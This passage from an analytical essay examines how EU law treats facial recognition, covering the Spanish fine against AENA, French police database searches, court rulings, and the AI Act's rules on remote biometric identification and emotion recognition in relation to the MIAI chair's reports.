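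The EDPB's opinion did not examine whether passengers' consent was valid, according to PPC Land's *Facial recognition in airports*. Riehle's *EDPB Opinion on Facial Recognition Technology at Airports* notes that the opinion covered lounges as well as security, baggage drop-off and boarding.

In November 2025 the Spanish regulator's €10,043,002 fine against AENA became public. The Majorca Daily Bulletin (2025) reported that the regulator had also suspended all of AENA's biometric processing until the company carried out a valid DPIA. By then AENA had used the technology at eight airports, according to Travel Extra's *Record fine imposed on AENA for facial recognition irregularities*. The law firm CMS explains that AENA's existing DPIA failed to show that the processing was necessary and proportionate. The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025)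 reported that AENA had processed more data than a person checking documents would normally need.

AENA told Spain in English (2025) that passengers had given informed consent and that their data had never been at risk. It planned to appeal, according to Ara's *Record fine levied against Aena for facial recognition at El Prat airport*. The consent argument doesn't answer the main charge, because AENA still had a duty to assess necessity. The decision doesn't rule out face-based boarding in Spain, but AENA will probably have to change how it stores templates as well as rewrite its data protection impact assessment.

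### Live police use: the "de facto moratorium"

The published reports contain far less about police use than about access control. Part 1 contrasts "a kind of de facto moratorium" on live police use in the EU with years of use in the UK, but it includes no country-by-country survey to support the contrast, because Christakis and colleagues left the details for Part 5.

According to the reports, police acting under the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) can't rely on consent, because a person they can order to comply has no free choice. They need a specific law instead, and the reports found no adequate one. The rare live experiments in the EU therefore used volunteers and relied on the GDPR. Germany's federal government planned in late 2019 to give its police a legal basis but dropped the idea after a controversy. French proposals for trials had not become law by spring 2022.

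Kuhlmann describes a similar situation two years later. Eleven EU countries were using facial recognition, but mostly in local experiments. Police mainly used it after a crime, to compare a suspect's picture with an existing database. She considers this a fairly limited interference with people's rights, whereas scanning a public place affects everyone who passes the camera, whether or not they have any link to a crime.

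### Searching police photographs

The chair published a study of criminal investigations separately from the series. In this article, announced in January 2023, Christakis and Lodie discuss a case that La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, brought before the Conseil d'État. The group asked the court to strike down the rule that lets police search the TAJ file by face, arguing that the searches were not "absolutely necessary", the standard in the French version of the LED.

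The court rejected the claim in 2022. It held that the amount of data available to the police made facial recognition absolutely necessary, and that its use was proportionate to the aim of fighting crime. Christakis and Lodie link the ruling to a position taken by the Italian regulator and conclude that states tend to accept face searches after a crime. The EDPB and the draft AI Act also seemed to allow these searches, as long as there were a suitable national law and safeguards.

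This case differs from that of the French schools, where badges offered an obvious alternative. Officers could hardly compare one photo with millions of portraits by eye. But the court's reasoning has a weakness, because the police could make automated searches seem more necessary by collecting more photographs. La Quadrature also objected to the size of the file, pointing out in Civic Space Watch's *The Council of State saves massive use of facial recognition* that TAJ includes suspects whether or not a court convicted them.

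The EU's Court of Justice has since questioned how French police collect the photographs, in a case about a protester who refused to give police their biometric data after an arrest in Paris in 2020. On 19 March 2026 the court ruled that suspicion alone does not make it strictly necessary to take someone's fingerprints and photograph, and that police must briefly explain their reasons to the person. EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France’s police profiling* (2026), an article by La Quadrature, calls for the deletion of millions of records. The judgment dealt with collecting data rather than searching it by face, so it did not overturn the 2022 decision, but it weakens any argument that relies on the size of the file.

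### Whether the contrast with the UK still holds

France and the UK still differed clearly on live facial recognition in 2026. London's police were scanning tens of thousands of faces in a single deployment and had defeated a legal challenge. Kuhlmann describes an earlier ruling against the police, in which the Court of Appeal found the rules too vague about whom officers could put on a watchlist and where they could use the cameras.

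The French law that allowed automated video analysis for the 2024 Olympics excluded facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *French top court OKs AI surveillance at Olympics but no biometrics*. In *Municipality of Nice* (2026), decided on 30 January, the Conseil d'État ruled against the city's use of such analysis to detect vehicles parked illegally outside schools. The court's summary, *Current legislation does not permit algorithmic processing of CCTV images*, explains that French law allows video surveillance but does not mention algorithms that continuously analyse the images, and that this omission does not make them legal. Police would presumably also need a specific law to use facial recognition on passers-by.

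French law isn't evidence of what police do in the other 26 member states, where practice may have changed since Kuhlmann's survey. The AI Act has also made part of the informal moratorium binding, with exceptions.

Biometric Update reported that French officers gained access to face search in the police database TAJ on their phones in 2025, after a desktop version in 2022. An officer can now photograph someone and search millions of portraits on the spot. Official accounts conflict on whether officers may do this during identity checks. According to La Quadrature's article in Civic Space Watch, the interior minister said in 2021 that police used the search in simple identity checks as well as investigations, but a minister said in April 2026 that using it in identity checks was banned. Members of the gendarmerie say access to the database is closely monitored, while La Quadrature accuses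 the interior ministry of knowingly organising illegal surveillance.

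## Testing the AI Act's rules against the reports' categories

The European Commission's draft of the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, used the term "remote biometric identification" (RBI) rather than "facial recognition". RBI meant identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a database, without knowing beforehand whether they would be present. The term covers voices and gaits as well as faces, but not one-to-one checks of a claimed identity. The draft banned the police from using RBI live in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions, and classed all other RBI systems as "high-risk". The European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) described the aim as limiting systems that could lead to ubiquitous surveillance. Many people thought the draft was too weak, while others feared lawmakers would make it too strict.

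### For a ban, for safeguards, and use by use

European Digital Rights (EDRi) called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in May 2020. Patrick Breyer, an MEP in the Green group, and 44 organisations supported the call, according to *Biometric Mass Surveillance*, the MIAI chair's account of a workshop Breyer hosted that December. The Reclaim Your Face campaign defined such surveillance as processing people's biometric data "in an indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted manner". In August 2021 EDRi asked for a ban on RBI in publicly accessible places "for any purpose", and on all automated recognition of human features there. Sergey Lagodinsky, another Green MEP, proposed an amendment that would have banned RBI by companies as well as public bodies and removed the exceptions for the police.

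In their joint opinion of June 2021, the EU's data protection regulators called those exceptions "flawed". They proposed a "general ban" that also covered gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and keystrokes.

French politicians in the governing majority wanted trials with safeguards. Cédric O, the minister for digital affairs, told senators in March 2022 that experiments were needed because identification did not yet work perfectly, and that Parliament and civil society should supervise them. Didier Baichère's bill of May 2021 would have allowed trials in four areas: access and payment, public safety, marketing, and health or social services. Jean-Michel Mis, in a report for the prime minister, recommended testing live recognition in public places. He accepted that people's rights were at stake but argued that the state had to balance them against security.

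Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, also preferred safeguards. He said a complete ban would disregard benefits such as tracking down criminals or training self-driving vehicles to recognise humans. The second example illustrates the confusion the reports criticise, since a car has to detect people in the road but doesn't have to identify them.

Respondents to the Commission's consultation before the draft were also divided. A general ban on RBI in public spaces had the support of 28%, while 29.2% wanted specific EU rules or guidelines before anyone used it, and 15% would have allowed it in certain cases. Only 6.2% thought no further rules were necessary. The respondents were people and organisations who chose to take part, so the figures don't measure European opinion as a whole.

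Christakis and colleagues asked both camps to specify which uses they meant, and did not side with either in the published parts. They left their general recommendations for Part 6.

Campaigners reply that scanning a public place is harmful whatever it is called. Reclaim Your Face counts facial recognition as mass surveillance because it takes people's face data and uses it "to watch and analyse them". In Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use in public spaces under the microscope in EAB event*, Catherine Jasserand, a KU Leuven researcher who studied the subject for three years, similarly argued that live systems inevitably involve mass surveillance because they process data from everyone in view.

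The reports' classification partly supports this, since it treats every live scan of a crowd as large-scale. But Christakis and colleagues would still assess whether each scan was necessary and proportionate, while the campaigners think no such assessment could justify one. The campaigners' argument is weaker for an access gate that processes only the people who step up to it.

### Six uses under three sets of rules

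The table applies the two proposals and the adopted Act to six uses from the reports. "Restricted" means the rules allow the use but impose duties on those who make or operate the system. "Untouched" refers only to the AI rules, because data protection law applies to all six uses.

| Use | Commission's 2021 draft | Regulators' "general ban", read literally | AI Act as adopted and amended |
|---|---|---|---|
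| Face check at a passport gate | Untouched | Banned | Untouched |
| Consent-based boarding | Probably untouched | Banned | Probably untouched |
| Police photo search | Restricted | Unclear | Restricted from December 2027 |
| Live police scan | Banned, with exceptions | Banned | Banned since February 2025, with exceptions |
| Live supermarket scan | Restricted | Banned | Restricted from December 2027 |
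| Emotion recognition | Restricted | Banned in public places | Banned at work and in education since February 2025, with exceptions; restricted elsewhere |

The regulators' position on photo searches is unclear because they wrote of recognition "in publicly accessible spaces", and a detective may search a database from a police station using a photo from a street camera.

**Live police scans.** The ban in *Article 5* of the adopted Act covers live RBI in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. Police may use it only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

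- a targeted search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in a serious crime

The last exception is narrower than in the Commission's draft, which would have allowed searches for suspects in 32 categories of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final list has 16 categories, and the maximum sentence must be at least four years, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* sets out. Before police can use any of the exceptions, their member state must pass a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start scanning and apply for approval within 24 hours.

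The draft Act treated police photo searches mainly as a product safety matter. Developers would have had to meet requirements on accuracy, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight before selling a system, but the police would not have needed permission to search. Article 26 of the adopted Act requires the police to get approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours when they search for a suspect or convicted person. They do not need approval when they are first trying to identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. This exception covers much of what investigators do with a photo of an unknown person, so the duty may affect fewer searches than it first appears to.

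**Supermarket scans.** The police ban does not cover a shop that scans every customer for people it has barred. The shop's system is high-risk, however. The GDPR's restrictions on biometric data also apply, so data protection regulators can stop such scans. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act leaves the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive in force, apart from specific provisions on matters such as correcting bias.

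The draft Act mostly required operators to tell people that emotion recognition was being used on them, with stricter rules for police and border authorities. The adopted Act bans the practice in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, and classifies it as high-risk elsewhere. A school could not use cameras to judge whether pupils were bored, but a shop could still analyse its customers' expressions if it complied with the other rules.

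The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for biometric systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also banned AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but did not change the ban on live police scans.

Many systems will have more time to comply, or may never have to. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble to the amending law, new units of the same unchanged model are also exempt, so a supermarket could install one in 2029 without triggering the rules. Systems intended for public authorities, including the police, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

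The Commission published guidelines on the banned practices on 4 February 2025. They are not binding, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that authorities must assess each case separately. The classifications above are therefore open to revision, especially for boarding gates.

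### Real-time or later, one face or many

The draft called a system "real-time" if it captured, compared and identified faces "without a significant delay", and "post" otherwise. The adopted Act keeps this distinction but doesn't define a significant delay in minutes or hours. Christakis and colleagues accepted that timing could matter in a risk assessment but thought scale was often more significant. They cited the legal scholar Nóra Ní Loideáin, who asked why a delay between taking a picture and searching for the face should determine how intrusive the search is. Campaigners wanted the ban to cover both real-time and post systems.

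One reasonable argument for treating live scans more strictly is that an alert may lead officers to stop someone within seconds, with little chance to check it, while investigators working from a photo have time to look for other evidence. In a 2019 burglary case in Lyon, a defendant challenged the facial recognition search that had identified him. The court sided with the prosecutor, who said the search was only one of several tools the police had used.

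But timing alone separates some uses that are almost identical. If police film a demonstration and compare every face in the recording with a database the next day, they process as many people as in a live scan and have no more reason to suspect them. The 2021 draft would have banned the live scan, subject to its exceptions, and allowed the search of the recording. Jasserand raised a related objection, that searching for faces later requires constant recording beforehand.

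The adopted Act partly closes this gap. Once the high-risk duties apply, it will forbid police to use later identification in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of crime or a missing person. It is uncertain how much this will prevent. If one demonstrator broke a window, the police might argue that the crime justified identifying everyone in the footage.

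When French officers photograph someone in the street and immediately search the police database TAJ, the search is live but concerns only one person. Under the reports' categories, it would count as a photo search. It probably also falls outside the Act's ban on live facial recognition, because the Act's preamble preserves identity checks in the presence of the person concerned. Whether officers may do it would still depend on national law.

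Lawmakers gave a lot of weight to who was searching and for what purpose. The number of people scanned explains the adopted rules no better than timing does. The Act lets a member state permit a search for one missing child, even if it scans thousands of passers-by. A supermarket might scan as many people as the police, but the ban applies only to the police. The rules therefore support the reports' decision to classify uses by purpose as well as by the number of faces.

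### Whether a ban would catch access control

In Part 3, Christakis and colleagues warned that a broad ban on "biometric recognition in public spaces" would probably prohibit every use of the technology for access control. This is a fair criticism of some proposals. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement used almost exactly those words. Taken literally, EDRi's demand for a ban on automated recognition of human features would also cover passport gates, and so would the regulators' joint opinion. But as Christakis and colleagues say, the warning doesn't apply to Lagodinsky's amendment, which used the narrower term RBI. It is also hard to apply to Reclaim Your Face's definition, because a gate that checks willing passengers is neither indiscriminate nor arbitrarily targeted.

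The 2021 draft was ambiguous about some access systems. Its definition of RBI clearly excluded passport gates, but the boarding system MONA identified passengers rather than verifying a claimed identity. Christakis and colleagues asked in a footnote whether such a system was less "remote" than others, and whether lawmakers should create a category of "non-remote biometric identification".

The adopted Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people "without their active involvement". A MONA passenger had to accept the terms before the camera came on, which looks like active involvement. The preamble also excludes systems that confirm a person's identity solely to give access to a service or a building. An airport that recognised enrolled passengers as they walked down a corridor would have a weaker case for active involvement, since the passengers might not notice the camera.

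A permanent version of MONA would still fail the test for central databases in the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion, so lawmakers didn't need a broad ban to stop the more intrusive forms of access control.

### Two definitions of biometric data

Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The Commission copied that condition into its draft AI Act, which defined emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data. The draft's rules might therefore not have applied at all to a camera that could infer a shopper's mood but not identify the shopper.

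In April 2022 lawmakers proposed two ways to fix this:

| Proposal | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| French presidency of the Council | Delete the condition about unique identification | Adopted |
| Parliament's two lead negotiators | Keep the definition and add "biometrics-based data", which may or may not identify someone | Dropped |

Christakis and colleagues had doubts about both. They found it "difficult to imagine" how the AI Act could define biometric data differently from the GDPR. They thought the new category would be confusing because it was so similar to the old one. Els Kindt had already counted four categories of data about physical characteristics in EU law, and the new category would have been a fifth. Christakis and colleagues also expected campaigners to demand the GDPR's special protections for it.

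The EU now has two definitions of biometric data, a situation the MIAI reports described as difficult to imagine. The AI Act's definition resembles the GDPR's but covers data whether or not it can identify the person, so the Act can regulate face analysis directly. For instance, it bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions or sexual orientation, although it exempts some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data.

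The same data may therefore be biometric under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. Datakalab's mask detector is a possible example. CNIL found that the detector could not identify anyone, but that finding would not settle whether its data is biometric under the AI Act.

Another difficulty is that, under the Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's definition. If a court read this as still requiring identification, many emotion recognition systems would again not be covered. That would defeat the apparent purpose of the deletion, so a court would probably prefer the wider reading, but the text doesn't rule out the narrower one.

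### Did the reports influence the law?

The chair had access to people working on the Act before the project began. On 26 April 2021, five days after the Commission published its draft, the chair held a workshop on the facial recognition rules in association with Microsoft. The announcement, *Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition Technology in Europe*, describes the workshop as an invitation-only event at Microsoft's Data Science & Law Forum.

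Christakis's *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation* (2021) lists 30 participants, including five Commission officials, four Microsoft employees, four people from Europol and the Belgian police, and one person from Idemia, a supplier of facial recognition. Mis, the French MP who later recommended live trials, also took part. AlgorithmWatch represented civil society. The organisers had invited NGOs from the Reclaim Your Face campaign, but they could not attend, so the discussion lacked the best-known advocates of a ban.

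The participants agreed that the draft ban would not cover private companies, identification after the fact, places closed to the public or one-to-one checks. They thought the Commission had not banned live police use completely mainly because policing and national security are largely matters for member states, so the draft left each country to decide whether to use the exceptions. An earlier leaked draft would have required authorities to publish planned police uses for public comment for at least 15 working days. According to the workshop report, the drafters dropped this requirement because they considered it too burdensome.

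None of this can show that the reports influenced the draft, because work on the reports started in June 2021. Some participants did stay involved. Peter Fussey and the Commission's Irina Orssich later reviewed the reports, so at least one official responsible for AI policy knew their arguments.

Christakis also spoke about regulators' differing positions across Europe at a 2023 European Association for Biometrics event. Biometric Update reported that the European Parliament was about to vote on the Act that week. Its article doesn't name the reports, and a talk to specialists is evidence of interest in the research, but not that legislators acted on it.

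Citations would be better evidence that the reports were used, but how often legislators and scholars have cited them is not yet established. Even a citation in a parliamentary paper would show only that its author knew the reports. Showing that the reports changed the law would require something like an amendment that adopted their reasoning and acknowledged the source.

The reports' timing also limits how much they could have influenced the Act. The French presidency and Parliament's negotiators proposed their definitions of biometric data in April 2022, a month before Part 1 came out. The rule on "active involvement" resolves an ambiguity that Christakis and colleagues raised in Part 3, but others could have noticed it too. Lawmakers also went against the authors' views by keeping the distinction between real-time and later identification and by giving the AI Act its own definition of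 biometric data.
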